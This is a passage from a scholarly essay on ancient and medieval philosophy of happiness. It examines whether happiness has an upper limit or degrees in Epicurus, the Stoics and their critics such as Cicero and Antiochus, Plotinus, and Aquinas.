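The objection does not refute Epicurus, but it does not settle the question about time either. In a letter to his mother, which Mitsis cites as evidence against Long and Sedley, Epicurus says, "while I am alive, I know joy to the same degree as the gods." Yet the words "while I am alive" fit Long and Sedley's reading rather well. Epicurus claims only the same level of joy as the gods, and a god who was no happier than him on any given day could still have endlessly more happy days.

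A passage in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (translated by Hicks, 1925) is harder to reconcile with these promises. Just before copying out the letter to Menoeceus, he reports that Epicureans recognise two kinds of happiness. The highest possible, "such as the gods enjoy," cannot increase, while the other admits "addition and subtraction of pleasures."

If only gods can have the highest kind of happiness, human happiness can always increase, and no human can rival Zeus. This would also contradict Doctrine 18. The contradiction might be avoided if the pleasures added and subtracted are only variations, like the figs and the flute, which don't change how happy anyone is. But then human happiness would not increase, and there would be no contrast with the gods.

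Epicurus more likely mentioned the gods as an example. On this reading, any god or human who is free from pain and fear has the highest kind of happiness, and people who are happy but below the limit have the lesser kind. Epicurus needs a category like this for people like the woman with mild arthritis, who can be happy but would be happier if her hands stopped hurting.

Diogenes states the distinction in one sentence without explaining it, so this interpretation can only be a reasonable guess. But it fits what Epicurus wrote to a friend as he was dying. He called the day a happy one because he was glad to remember their conversations, although his bladder and bowels hurt as badly as they possibly could. His happiness that day did not rival Zeus's, and an hour without pain would have increased it.

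## The Stoics: virtue and happiness without degrees

The Stoics thought that virtue is the only good, and that a perfectly virtuous person, whom they called the sage, is completely happy even when ill, poor or under torture. Health, money, extra years or an hour without pain could not make the sage any happier. They thought everyone else is unhappy, including people who are nearly virtuous.

Cicero sets out the Stoic case in Book III of *De Finibus* through the speaker Marcus Cato, a Roman senator famous for his strict principles. Brunner (2010), in *Totas Paginas Commovere?*, considers this the fullest surviving account of the case, but argues that Cicero's point of view is liable to distort it. Many scholars think the early Stoics based their ethics on the rational order of the universe, which plays almost no part in Cato's main argument. Apparent weaknesses in that argument may therefore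 be Cicero's fault.

### From nature to perfect virtue

Cato argues that babies want whatever keeps them healthy before they have ever felt pleasure or pain, so their basic impulse is to preserve themselves. As children grow up, they learn to choose useful things regularly, and later to choose them for good reasons. If all goes well, they end up caring more about acting reasonably than about anything they get by it. Cato compares this to coming to like a new friend better than the person who made the introduction.

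The Stoic argument, put together from Cato and other sources, goes like this:

1. Happiness is the end, and it consists in living in agreement with nature.
2. Human beings are rational by nature, so they live in agreement with nature when their reason is in perfect order. This is virtue.
3. Nothing is good except virtue and what shares in it, such as virtuous acts.
4. So only virtue can make a life happy, and nothing else can make it happier.
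5. Virtue is a perfect condition, which cannot become tighter or slacker.
6. So happiness has no degrees.

Zeno defined the goal of life as living consistently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus*, Cleanthes took this to mean living consistently with nature, and Chrysippus described it as living by one's experience of what happens by nature. Chrysippus also held that living viciously is the same as living unhappily.

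For step 3, Cato argues that whatever is good is praiseworthy, and that whatever is praiseworthy is honorable, so only what is honorable is good. Most people would reject the first premise, since a person may be glad of good teeth without deserving praise for them. Cato replies that a good thing must be desirable, therefore pleasing, therefore esteemed, and therefore praiseworthy. But a sunny morning is desirable and pleasing, and nobody praises it as they praise an honest man.

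Diogenes Laertius reports a better argument. What is good always benefits, just as heat always warms, but people can use health and wealth well or badly. A burglar, for example, can use his health to break into houses. This shows that health is not good for everyone who has it. It could still be good for someone who uses it well, as Aristotle thought, so the Stoics have to insist that all the good in such a case comes from the use.

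For step 5, the Roman Stoic Seneca, in *Letters to Lucilius*, compares virtue to a carpenter's rule, which cannot bend without ceasing to be straight. In another of these letters, *On Various Aspects of Virtue*, he writes that nothing is straighter than the straight, and that anything able to increase is still imperfect. He concludes that all goods are equal because they all agree with nature, just as senators who vote for a motion all agree with it equally. (The example is less helpful than it looks. Elsewhere Seneca says that when he approves of only part of a motion, he asks for it in two parts and votes for one of them.)

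By definition, nothing can improve what is perfect, but this does not show that virtue has a perfect state. Nothing is larger than the largest number either, but there is no largest number. The Stoics need virtue to have a maximum, as straightness does and strength does not. Seneca's definition of virtue as "a true and never-swerving judgment" gives them some support, because someone who never errs about what to choose cannot err any less, though she could still learn more astronomy. If virtue is freedom from error, it has a maximum, whether or not anyone has ever reached it.

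### Things worth having that are not good

The Stoics thought a sage who caught pneumonia was exactly as happy as before, but they still expected him to send for a doctor.

Aristo, an early Stoic, saw no reason to prefer one thing to another, except virtue to vice. Cato objects that wisdom would then have no function, since choosing well requires some difference between the options. The other Stoics therefore divided up the things that are neither good nor bad. They called health, sound senses, freedom from pain, wealth and reputation "preferred", and illness, poverty and disgrace "rejected". Other things, such as having an odd number of hairs on one's head, were neither preferred nor rejected. Kidd (2009) explains in *The Relation of Stoic Intermediates to the Summum Bonum* that the Stoics considered this whole class indifferent with regard to the highest good, but not equally valueless.

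Zeno took the word "preferred", which literally means "promoted", from life at court. A king promotes his ministers, but nobody speaks of promoting the king. In the same way, health can rank high among the things we choose without being even a minor good.

Cato says that the value of virtue differs from the value of health in kind, not in amount. We recognise honey as sweet by its own flavour, without comparison, and we recognise the good in a similar way. Acquiring more health or money gives a man more of the same kind of value but brings him no nearer to having a good, just as making a stick longer does not make it straighter.

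Dion sends for the doctor because health is a reasonable thing to choose. Seneca likewise says that, given the chance, he will choose health and strength, "but the good involved will be my judgment" about them. He also says that the good in dressing neatly lies in the choice rather than in the toga.

Cato's example is an archer who does everything he can to aim straight. His end is to aim well, and hitting the target is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired." If a gust of wind carries the arrow away, he has still achieved his end. Most archers aim well in order to hit something, but people sometimes treat games the way Cato's archer treats shooting. A woman may try hard to win at cards even though her real aim is to play well, which she could not do without trying to win.

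The Stoics separate happiness from reasonable choice so far that a Stoic does not consider his own happiness in deciding whether to go on living. Cato says that a sage may rightly leave life while he is supremely happy, if his circumstances are mostly contrary to nature or soon will be. A fool, meaning anyone who is not a sage, should stay alive if he has mostly natural advantages, even though he is miserable. His misery gives him no reason to die, and living longer will not increase it.

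### Wisdom with health and without it

The Peripatetics, as Aristotle's followers were known, thought that bodily and external goods contribute to happiness. Carneades, who headed Plato's Academy in the second century BCE, maintained that the Stoics disagreed with them only about words, because both schools would rather be healthy than ill. Cato answers that the disagreement is real, and he shows where it lies by comparing wisdom alone with wisdom and health together:

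If wisdom and health are both goods, the two together are more desirable than wisdom alone.

Health has some value, but it is not a good.

So wisdom with health need not be more desirable than wisdom alone.

Virtue therefore passes the test in Plato's *Philebus*, that the good must not become more desirable when something else is added to it. A Peripatetic would not accept the argument, because he denies its second premise, but it does answer Carneades. Peripatetics must say that an honest act is more desirable without pain than with it, which Stoics must deny.

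The first premise is surprising, however, because Cato has just said that having more goods, even *true* goods, does not make a life happier. If so, two goods need not be better than one. He may be stating only what the Peripatetics have to accept.

Cato then compares bodily advantages with a lamp in sunlight, a drop of honey in the Aegean, an extra sixpence for Croesus (a proverbially rich king) and a single step on the journey to India. These comparisons are meant to show that virtue makes health and comfort insignificant, but they support a weaker conclusion than he needs. Croesus with another sixpence is still sixpence richer. If virtue were worth 1,000,000 and health 1, a healthy sage would score 1,000,001, and a million advantages of that size would add as much value as virtue itself. Cato thinks health adds nothing, because its value differs in kind from virtue's and the two cannot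 be added on a common scale.

At least one Stoic seems to have accepted the weaker conclusion. Seneca reports that Antipater, a leader of the school in the second century BCE, allowed external things a very slight influence on the highest good. Seneca objects that it is absurd to be dissatisfied with daylight unless a tiny fire adds to it. But a fire does add a little light to daylight, so the comparison fits Antipater's view rather well.

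According to Diogenes Laertius, two later Stoics, Panaetius and Posidonius, went further. They denied that virtue is enough by itself and said that people also need health, strength and some means of living. If he is right, this was a serious departure. Cato cites another Stoic, Diogenes of Babylon, for the principle that nothing can be essential to a good unless it is itself a good. By that principle, if virtue required health, health would be a good.

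We have some reason to doubt the report, at least about Posidonius. Seneca criticises Antipater but, in the same letter, cites Posidonius as an ally who called the body "useless and fleeting flesh", fit only for taking in food. It seems unlikely that someone who wrote that thought health necessary for happiness.

### The right moment and the length of a life

Cato's comparison with opportuneness (*eukairia*), which means doing something at the proper moment, fits his doctrine better than the comparison with a lamp in sunlight. The lamp still adds some light, though too little to notice, whereas nothing can be added to perfect timing. A joke told at exactly the right moment would not be better timed if it went on for an hour. Cato says that right conduct and the good itself have likewise reached their proper measure and cannot increase.

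Cato uses the example of a shoe to make the same point about number and size. If a shoe's only merit is that it fits, a bigger shoe is no better than a smaller one, and many shoes are no better than a few. He means this to cover duration as well, where it is less convincing, because most people would prefer a shoe that fits for ten years to one that falls apart in a week. Cato could fairly reply that durability is a separate merit and that he was supposing fit to be the only one. But then the example illustrates his view of virtue without giving any reason to believe it.

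Cato's opponents argue that since lasting health is worth more than brief health, the same must be true of wisdom. Cato answers that an easy death or an easy childbirth does not improve by taking longer. He is right that good things do not always get better with time. But a quick death is better partly because dying is unpleasant, and people have no such reason to want wisdom to be brief.

Seneca compares an honorable life to a circle. A circle's size "affects its area, not its shape", and an honorable life is equally honorable whether it lasts a hundred years or a day. This explains why the Stoics would refuse to add up the happiness in a life. To them, forty happy years are no happier than one, just as forty circles are no rounder than one.

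The amount a virtuous person does may still seem to matter. A doctor who treats her patients well for forty years does much more than one who dies after a year, and many people would say she has the better life. The Stoics partly accommodate this view. Cato says that although virtue and vice cannot increase in degree, each can be "expanded and widened in scope." Seneca writes that virtue is sometimes exercised in governing kingdoms and sometimes only in a poor man's house, but that it is just as great there and the man is just as happy. This makes sense if virtue is freedom from error, because someone who makes ten decisions and gets them all right is as free from error as someone who does the same with ten thousand.

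The Stoics can also explain why a happy person might reasonably want to live longer, which was difficult for Epicurus. In *On the Quality, as Contrasted with the Length, of Life*, Seneca consoles his friend Lucilius for the death of the philosopher Metronax. He classes age among the external things and says that a short life can be perfect, just as a short man can. He would not refuse a few more years, but without them he will still have lacked nothing essential to happiness. Extra years are therefore much like health, worth choosing though they add nothing to happiness. Epicurus had no such class of things. He thought we choose everything for pleasure, and he wrote that unlimited time contains no more pleasure than limited time, so a happy person seems to have no reason to choose more of it.

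Other parts of the letter are less persuasive. Seneca contrasts short but admirable books with the notoriously long *Annals* of Tanusius. The comparison shows that a good short life is better than a bad long one, but a reader who loved the short book might still be sorry that there was no second volume. Seneca also says that another year would only have been like the years before it, but if those years were happy, most people would see that as a reason to want another.

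### Nearly wise

The Stoics held that there was nothing between virtue and vice, whereas the Peripatetics recognised an intermediate state of moral improvement. Diogenes Laertius reports the Stoics' argument that a man must be either just or unjust, in the same way that a stick must be either straight or crooked.

Cato uses two examples to argue that being close to virtue is not the same as having some of it. A drowning man just below the surface can no more breathe than one at the bottom. A puppy about to open its eyes is as blind as one just born, which is meant to show that the point applies even to someone who is improving and has almost become virtuous.

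A person who becomes wise may not change outwardly at all. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the sage's new understanding turns the same sort of conduct into "right actions". If a man repaid one debt out of habit on Monday, became wise overnight, and repaid another out of perfect understanding on Tuesday, he would go from complete misery to complete happiness while doing the same thing.

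If there is no middle condition, people who lose their virtue must also lose all their happiness at once. Chrysippus thought this could happen through drunkenness or melancholy, while Cleanthes thought a sage's grasp of the truth was too secure for this to happen. Cato seems to agree with Cleanthes. He calls Solon's warning to Croesus unwise, because if Croesus had ever been happy, he would have remained so until his funeral pyre.

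The argument for a limit on happiness does not show that everyone below the limit is equally unhappy. Straightness has a maximum, but a slightly bent stick is still less crooked than one bent double. Diogenes Laertius reports another Stoic comparison, in which a man one furlong from the town of Canopus and a man a hundred furlongs away are equally not in Canopus. Both are outside the town, but the first man is much closer to it.

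In *Stoic Virtue*, Siscoe defends the idea that virtue requires perfection by appealing to how adjectives work. "Tall" has no maximum, whereas "straight" strictly applies only to things that are completely straight. Even so, we can call one bent nail straighter than another. If "virtuous" works like "straight", we can say that one ordinary person is more virtuous than another although neither is strictly virtuous. This makes the Stoic standard much less strange, but it also suggests that people can fall short of it to different degrees, and so perhaps be unhappy to different degrees.

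Chrysippus resisted this conclusion. In *De Stoicorum repugnantiis*, Plutarch reports that Chrysippus held no vice to be greater than another, but also accuses him of contradicting himself. Seneca was more flexible. When he imagines Lucilius asking whether there is a sheer drop just below wisdom, he answers, "I think not." He divides people who are making progress into three classes by how far they have escaped vices and passions, and sees great distances between them, though he still counts them all as fools.

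### The sage and Zeus

Aristotle thought God is in a better state than any human being, but the Stoics thought a sage is as happy as Zeus. According to Plutarch, Chrysippus wrote in the third book of *On Nature* that Zeus is right to be proud of his life, and that all good men may be equally proud of theirs, since Zeus does not surpass them in anything. In another work, Plutarch quotes Chrysippus as saying that Zeus is no more virtuous than Dion.

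The Stoic claim that a sage is as happy as Zeus follows from the rest of their theory. Seneca says that gods and human beings share reason, which is already perfect in the gods and can become perfect in us. If happiness is perfect reason, and perfect reason has no degrees, then any being that has it is as happy as Zeus. A superior being could be happier than a sage only by having something better than perfect reason, and the Stoics thought nothing was better.

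The Stoics do not count power as a good, so Zeus's greater power does not make him happier than Dion. Seneca compares the two to equally skilled pilots, one of whom has a larger ship. Zeus also lives much longer, but Seneca argues that when two wise men die at different ages, the older one was not happier, and that the same must be true of a god and a man.

Seneca argues that pleasure and wealth are not goods because God has no banquets, sex or money. If these things were goods, human beings would be better off than God, which Seneca finds incredible. The argument will appeal only to someone who already believes that God lacks nothing good. Aristotle, who also thought the gods had no use for money, could answer that a thing may be good for a human being without being good for a god.

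In another letter Seneca gives the sage one advantage over the gods, which is that a god is free from fear by nature while a wise man has freed himself. Taken literally, this would undo their equality, because virtue would have degrees if earning his courage made the sage better than Zeus. If earning it doesn't make him better, the advantage doesn't matter to happiness. Seneca was probably encouraging Lucilius to study philosophy, and he says elsewhere that he is "far from being a perfect person."

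## Ancient objections to the Stoics, and their replies

Philosophers of other schools attacked the Stoic account of happiness for more than three centuries. Some said the Stoics agreed with Aristotle's followers and had only invented new words. Others found contradictions in what the Stoics said about health, pain and time.

Much of the evidence comes from Cicero, who argued on both sides. He attacks the Stoics in Book IV of *De Finibus* but largely defends them in *Whether Virtue Alone Be Sufficient for a Happy Life*, the fifth book of his *Tusculan Disputations*. When a companion in the later book reminds him of what he wrote in *De Finibus*, Cicero answers that Academics like him "live from hand to mouth" and say whatever strikes them as probable.

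### A quarrel about words

Carneades (died 129 BCE) thought that the Stoics and the Peripatetics differed only in words, and the *Tusculan Disputations* describe him as a kind of honorary arbitrator between them. He argued that the Stoics called "advantages" the same things that the Peripatetics called "goods", and that neither school valued wealth or health more than the other did.

In *De Finibus*, Cato replies that the Stoics and Peripatetics disagree about whether bodily advantages contribute to happiness. He thinks they also disagree about whether a wise man can be happy on the rack, because he cannot be if pain is an evil, but can be if it is not.

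Cicero asks what practical difference it makes to call money "preferred" rather than good. He invites Cato to prove that people would be readier to despise money if they used the Stoic term. His friend Marcus Piso used to joke that "preferred" made money sound more important, since it was a longer word and seemed to mean "placed before other things". Cicero also noticed that when the Stoic Panaetius wrote to a friend about enduring pain, he never used what should have been his best argument, that pain is not an evil.

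Plutarch repeats an old joke comparing Zeno to a man whose sour wine could be sold neither as wine nor as vinegar, because Zeno's "preferred" things could pass neither as good nor as indifferent. Chrysippus said that people who care nothing for health and money are mad, and that a sage would turn three somersaults for a talent, a large sum of silver. Yet he also said that a good man who loses his whole estate has lost no more than a small coin. He even let people call preferred things "good", provided they understood what they meant by it.

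This concession seems to count against Carneades. Chrysippus was relaxed about the word because he thought the disagreement was about something else.

Antiochus of Ascalon (died 69 or 68 BCE), who taught Cicero in Athens, seems to have turned the complaint into a dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antiochus of Ascalon*. Either preferred things really are indifferent, and the Stoics have no more basis for choosing between them than Aristo had, or they are goods under another name. The Stoics answer that a man can have a reason to choose health even though it doesn't make him any happier. Most of the later dispute is about whether this is possible.

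Piso, who speaks for Antiochus in Book V of Cicero's *De Finibus*, compares two Romans. Quintus Metellus held the highest offices and left four successful sons, three of whom had been consuls. Regulus died in captivity from hunger and lack of sleep. If both men were wise, a Stoic would say that Metellus's life was preferable but not happier. Piso calls it happier, but adds that he doesn't value it even slightly more than the Stoics do.

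Piso is right that he and the Stoics agree about which life to choose, but they disagree about what Regulus has lost. On Piso's view, Regulus has lost some of his happiness and has something to be sorry about, whereas a Stoic would tell him that he has lost nothing good. The difference is therefore more than verbal, even if, as Cicero suspected, the Stoic doctrine would not make anyone braver on the rack.

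Cicero himself supplies another reason to think so. Long, in *Academic Eloquence and the End of Cicero's De Finibus*, points out that Cicero calls the Stoic theory consistent and Antiochus's theory inconsistent, in which case they can hardly be the same theory. (This is A. G. Long, not the A. A. Long who wrote with Sedley on Epicurus.)

### A small addition is still an addition

The Stoics had said that health next to virtue is like a lamp in sunlight or a drop of honey in the sea. Cicero accepts in Book IV that some things are too small to matter, but he denies that health is one of them. He compares it to an extra enjoyable month for a man who has already had ten enjoyable years. The man would be happy without the month, but it would still be worth having.

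Cicero also argues that something nobody notices may still count, since a halfpenny is still part of Croesus's fortune. If the Stoics say that health is *too small* to affect happiness, they are measuring it on the same scale as virtue, where even the smallest amount makes a difference.

The Stoics' best reply is to give up the comparisons with the lamp and the honey and rely on the claim that virtue and health differ in kind. We might describe a life with two numbers, the first for virtue (1 if the person has it, 0 if not) and the second for health, money and other natural advantages. A sick sage might then be (1, 2) and a healthy sage (1, 9). Only the first number measures happiness, so the two sages are equally happy. Raising the second number to a million would not change this, because the two numbers are not added together.

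Cicero complains that the Stoics give people two tasks, to "adopt" some things and "desire" others, when a single end ought to cover both. A Stoic can answer that the tasks are connected, because the sage attends to the things he adopts in order to choose well, and choosing well is the end he desires. Cicero thinks it strange that the highest good should consist in trying to get something else.

Cicero also objects to an example the Stoics liked, in which a sage would rather have virtue and an oil-flask than virtue alone, but would be no happier for having the flask. He says that nobody cares about an oil-flask, whereas anyone freed from agony will be deeply grateful. He adds that even a sage on his way to the rack would not look like a man who had lost his oil-flask. The Stoics can accept all of this, since they never said that all advantages were equally important.

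Sharples, in *The Sufficiency of Virtue for Happiness*, thinks that nobody could face a choice between virtue alone and virtue with health. If it is right to choose health in a given situation, a man who refuses it acts wrongly, so he is left without virtue rather than with virtue alone. If it is wrong to choose health, a man who takes it does not keep his virtue. This is a good answer to the question of which a sage would choose, but it doesn't settle which of two sages has the better life when luck has made one healthy and the other ill, as it did with Metellus and Regulus.

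Cicero also rejects the Stoic argument that vice has no degrees because its opposite, virtue, cannot increase. He says the Stoics are using something doubtful to overturn something certain. Everyone can see that some people are worse than others, so if the Stoic idea of the highest good implies otherwise, the Stoics should change that idea. People can all be vicious without being equally vicious, just as lyres can all be out of tune by different amounts.

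This objection counts against the equality of vices but doesn't affect the limit on happiness, since an instrument can still be perfectly in tune. Zeno seems to have partly admitted such differences. According to Cicero, Zeno thought that some wrongs were forgivable and others not, and that Plato, though not a sage, had hope of becoming wise, while the tyrant Dionysius had none.

### Happy and happiest

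Antiochus tried to keep what was attractive in both schools. He agreed with the Stoics that virtue is enough for a happy life (*vita beata*), but he held that the happiest life (*vita beatissima*) also needs bodily goods, such as health, and external goods. His books are lost.

Cicero has Piso argue that a life of virtue deserves to be called happy even if it contains some pain, because we name a whole after its largest part. A field of wheat with a few weeds in it is still a wheat field, and a business that makes large profits is profitable even if it suffers a small loss. People called one Crassus "the man who never laughs" although he had laughed once.

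Suppose virtue is worth 1,000 points, luck can add or subtract up to 50, and a life is happy if it scores at least 900. Every sage is then happy, since even the unluckiest scores 950, but the luckiest scores 1,050 and is happier. Antiochus can therefore say both that virtue is sufficient for happiness and that happiness has degrees. Happiness still has an upper limit of 1,050 in this example, but virtue alone does not reach it.

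Graver (2016) points out in *Instruments and Impediments* that Antiochus's view is incompatible with that of the Aristotelians who thought we need external goods to act virtuously at all. If a man without money cannot be generous, and so cannot live virtuously, he lacks the lesser happiness as well as the greater.

Cicero asks Piso how anyone can be "happy, and yet not happy enough". Anything added to what is enough is excess, he says, but nobody is too happy, so nobody is happier than a happy man. This argument is weak because more than enough is not always too much. If 60 marks are enough to pass an exam, a student who gets 80 has not scored too many.

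A more serious charge is that Antiochus contradicts himself. Long sets it out as three claims:

- Virtue is sufficient for happiness.
- Illness and pain are evils.
- Nobody whose life contains evils is happy.

Virtuous people do fall ill, so the three claims cannot all be true. Cicero takes the third, that happiness excludes every evil, to be obvious, but Antiochus can reject it. In the *Tusculan Disputations* Cicero supports it by defining happiness as the enjoyment of good without any evil. He says that we don't call a man innocent if he has committed even a slight offence, and he thinks "happy" works the same way. Piso thinks it is more like "profitable", which can describe a business that has some losses. Most people would side with Piso, since they call a marriage happy even if the couple sometimes quarrel. The Stoics may use the word more strictly, but this does not make Antiochus inconsistent.

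Cicero makes a stronger objection when he asks about a man who is blind, infirm, seriously ill, exiled, childless, destitute and on the rack, all at once. The figures above assumed that bad luck could never subtract more than 50 in total. If each of these seven misfortunes subtracts 50, the man is left with 650 and is not happy. Antiochus has to say that virtue outweighs every possible combination of misfortunes. The Peripatetic Critolaus had imagined a pair of scales in which the goods of the soul outweighed the whole earth and sea, but this only states the claim more vividly. Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor, concluded that a man under torture cannot be happy, and Cicero credits him with consistency.

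Sharples observes that once misfortune can reduce a sage's happiness at all, people will apply their usual opinions about how much misfortune matters. The claim that virtue always outweighs misfortune then becomes harder to believe. This may explain why the Stoics did not accept a similar compromise.

### Wisdom for a moment

Plutarch, a Platonist who wrote around 100 CE, accuses Chrysippus of contradicting himself about whether the duration of happiness matters. Chrysippus often said that people who have been happy for a long time are no happier than those who have been happy for a moment. But in his *Moral Questions* he wrote that a man should not even stretch out a finger for wisdom that would last only a moment or come only at the very end of his life. Since the Stoics held that wisdom is happiness, Plutarch concludes that Chrysippus thought momentary happiness was both as desirable as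 eternal happiness and worth nothing.

In another essay Plutarch asks what good it would have done Lichas, whom Heracles hurled into the sea, to become virtuous in mid-air.

The Stoics can answer part of this objection as Seneca did, by treating extra years as worth selecting but not as part of happiness. If the first number measures happiness and the second measures what is worth selecting, another thirty years might take a sage from (1, 2) to (1, 9).

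This answer does not resolve the objection about the finger. If Lichas becomes wise in mid-air, his first number goes from 0 to 1, the greatest improvement possible for anyone, and this requires only one small movement. Wisdom belongs to the only kind of thing the Stoics consider good, so he could not reasonably pass it over as he might a preferred thing. By Chrysippus's own principles, Lichas should be willing to do even more than stretch out a finger to gain it.

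Chrysippus may instead have thought that equally good things could deserve unequal responses. Just before the remark about the finger, he says that good things do not all bring equal joy, nor good deeds equal pride. Elsewhere he says it would be absurd to boast of bravely enduring a wasp sting, although this is a virtuous act. This view is reasonable for boasting, but it is hard to see what he could mean by calling something a great good if it is not worth the slightest effort to get. Plutarch has the better argument as the text stands, but he quotes only a few lines, and the rest of the passage might have explained what Chrysippus meant.

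The simplest fix would be to withdraw the remark about the finger and keep the claim that time does not increase happiness. But the remark suggests that even Chrysippus found it hard to believe that a moment of happiness was as good as a lifetime.

### The essay attributed to Alexander

Alexander of Aphrodisias, a leading commentator on Aristotle, taught around 200 CE. The *Mantissa*, a collection of short essays under his name, contains ten pages against the claim that virtue is sufficient for happiness. Alexander may have written these pages, or they may come from his school. The oldest manuscript has 37 numbered arguments.

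Sharples thinks that many of these objections rest on misunderstandings of the Stoics. One is that a sage would have no reason to kill himself if his life was virtuous and therefore happy. But a Stoic sage kills himself only when it is the right thing to do, so he could not keep his virtue by staying alive. Three other objections are harder to answer.

One ancient critic of the Stoics compares virtue to a craft. Having the art of playing the pipes is different from playing them, and the critic argues that happiness likewise lies in using virtue, not just in having it. A piper does his proper work when he is healthy, has the pipes he wants and is not disturbed, so the critic concludes that virtue must need good conditions too.

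Seneca had already answered a similar argument in the first century. He says that a helmsman promises to use his knowledge and do his best, not to bring the ship home. A storm may sink the ship, but it does not make him steer worse, and it gives him more chance to show his skill. A sage too poor to teach people how to manage public affairs can still teach them how to manage poverty. When an opponent points out that clouds can block even the sun, Seneca replies that it shines just as brightly behind them. Sharples adds a comparison from Gisela Striker, in which a virtuoso on a bad instrument may give a better performance than a mediocre player on a good one, even if it sounds no better.

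Graver thinks this reply has a problem. If a sage's action can be invisible and change nothing, it is unclear whether he is acting or only ready to act. A paralysed sage might see a child fall into a river, judge correctly that someone should save her, and be ready to dive in if he could. Seneca has to say that his virtue is as fully active as that of a sage who pulls her out. His judgment is just as good, but he has not saved anyone. If what people do in the world is part of their happiness, then luck affects it and some sages are happier than others, as Aristotle would have expected.

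The author also argues that it is inconsistent to say that people naturally care about their bodies, parents, friends and fellow citizens, but that it makes no difference to them how any of these fare. Cicero had similarly argued that if a vine acquired senses and then reason, it would think reason its best part but still look after its roots and leaves.

The Stoics agree that a sage looks after his body and his friends, and deny only that his happiness depends on how well his body and friends fare. The argument shows that the Stoics need a further premise, such as that whatever is good always benefits, to get from a baby's instinct for self-preservation to the claim that virtue is the only good. But it doesn't show that everything we naturally care about is part of our happiness. Sharples treats this as a real disagreement that a clearer statement of the Stoic view would not remove.

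The last of the three is the most damaging. The author argues that if having the things we select makes no difference to the end, then selecting them is "empty and vain", a phrase Aristotle had used of desire without a final end.

The Stoics have two replies. The first is Cato's comparison of wisdom to acting and dancing, whose end is the performance itself, not a further product. The second is that the things a sage selects have some value because they accord with human nature, so a sage who chooses health over illness is not choosing at random. Chrysippus asked where he could find a starting point for right action if he left nature out.

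The critic can still ask why a man should care about that value if it adds nothing to his happiness. Many people today would find this easy to answer, since they think they have reasons to do things that will not make them happier. It was harder for the Stoics, who agreed with Aristotle that we do everything for the sake of happiness. They could have avoided the objection by giving up that assumption, but their argument that virtue is sufficient for happiness starts from it.

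## From Plotinus to Nozick: the limit revised, then abandoned

Chrysippus wavered over whether a moment of happiness was as good as a lifetime of it. Plotinus (c. 205–270 CE), a Platonist who taught in Rome, was sure it was and wrote a short treatise defending this view. Later thinkers kept part of the ancient limit on happiness for about a thousand years. English philosophers then began to describe happiness as always able to grow, most of them without arguing against the ancient view.

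### Plotinus on happiness and time

Plotinus, in *Happiness and Extension of Time*, the fifth treatise of his first *Ennead*, treats happiness as a condition that someone is actually in. His main argument is roughly this:

1. Happiness is an actual condition, so people have it only in the present.
2. Past happiness no longer exists.
3. Adding something that does not exist to something that does cannot make it greater.
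4. So past happiness cannot make anyone's happiness greater.

Plotinus argues that if happiness grew with time, everyone would be better off tomorrow than today whatever their character, and time would replace virtue as the measure of happiness. The gods would be happier now than they were long ago, but never perfectly happy, since there would always be more time to come.

This is a good argument against the view that the *level* of happiness rises as the years pass, but it does not refute the view that only the lifetime total rises. A god's total can grow forever even though he was never worse off than he is now.

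In *Enneads* I.5 (MacKenna's translation), Plotinus considers several ways in which a longer happiness might be greater. One man may have looked at something beautiful for longer than another. Plotinus says the extra time has helped him if he has come to see it more deeply, but that otherwise a single glance would have given him as much. A man might also have more happy memories, but Plotinus asks what pleasure there is in recalling yesterday's excellent dinner, let alone one from ten years ago. He thinks people dwell on past beauty only when their lives have none now. Epicurus would have disagreed. He called his last day happy because he remembered conversations with a friend.

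A longer life also leaves room for more good deeds. Plotinus replies that the good of a deed comes from the disposition behind it. A wicked man may save his country as well as a sage can, and the benefit to everyone is the same whoever does it, so the sage's happiness cannot consist in having saved it.

Long misery is a harder case, because if years of pain are worse than a day of it, years of happiness ought to be better than a day of it. Plotinus answers that a lingering illness increases the patient's misery because it becomes more severe, as the body weakens and the trouble becomes settled. If the illness stayed exactly the same, the patient would have only the trouble of the present moment.

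Plotinus is at least consistent here, since he, unlike Epicurus, treats happiness and misery alike. But a patient with a steady toothache still has good reason to want it to end on Monday rather than Friday.

The same difficulty arises when an objector compares a man who was happy all his life with one who became happy only at the end and another who began happy and lost it. Plotinus replies that this changes the subject, because the question was about happy people and the man who lost his happiness is not happy. He does not separately discuss the man who became happy late, but his view implies that this man is now as happy as the one who always was. That may be true, but hardly anyone choosing between those two lives would be indifferent.

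Plotinus comes closest to the modern view when he asks why we add up past time but not past happiness. He allows that we can count past time, just as we can count the dead. He objects only to treating past happiness as though it still existed and could outweigh present happiness.

With this concession, he grants nearly everything his opponent needs. We can correctly count the dead although none of them are alive, and we can count someone's happy years in the same way. Someone can prefer forty happy years to one without believing that the earlier years still exist.

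Plotinus has a further reason for not adding up years of happiness. He thinks happiness belongs to the best kind of life, the life of pure intellect, and that this life is eternal. By "eternal" he means outside time, so it has no earlier and later parts to add together. Layne (2023), who edited the treatise, identifies Aristotle's requirement of "a complete life" as one of its central targets. She translates *eudaimonia* as "well-being" here because, according to a review of her edition in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (2024), Plotinus separates it from the story of a person's life and from luck. The argument from timelessness depends on his account of eternity, which the arguments about memory and illness do not establish.

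Plotinus denies that happiness grows by lasting longer, but he does not go as far as the Stoics, because he allows that higher virtue brings greater happiness. When we call one person happier than another in this sense, he says, we are noting a "high-water mark", not the number of years the water stayed there. He also writes that people who live outside public life can be happier than men of affairs.

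### One supreme good, enjoyed in different degrees

Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), an Italian friar who tried to combine Aristotle's philosophy with Christian teaching, explained more exactly how happiness could have both a limit and degrees. In his *Summa Theologiae*, he asks whether one man can be happier than another, and begins with three arguments that nobody can. The first is that all the laborers in the vineyard receive the same penny in a parable in the Gospel of Matthew. The second is that happiness is the supreme good, which nothing can surpass. The third is that happiness satisfies all desire, so a happy person lacks no good that he could get, and no greater good is left for anyone else to have.

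The last of these arguments turns Aristotle's idea of self-sufficiency into a limit that everyone reaches equally. Aquinas counters all three with Jesus' saying that there are many mansions in his Father's house. Augustine had taken the mansions to mean different ranks of merit within the same eternal life.

Aquinas answers that "happiness" can mean either the good that makes people happy, which is God, or a person's enjoyment of that good. The good is the same for everybody and cannot be greater, but enjoyment of it varies because some people are better disposed to enjoy it. Suppose two sisters read the same perfect novel, and the older one enjoys it more because she has read and lived more. Both have the whole book, so a second copy would not help the younger sister, and there is no better novel for her to read.

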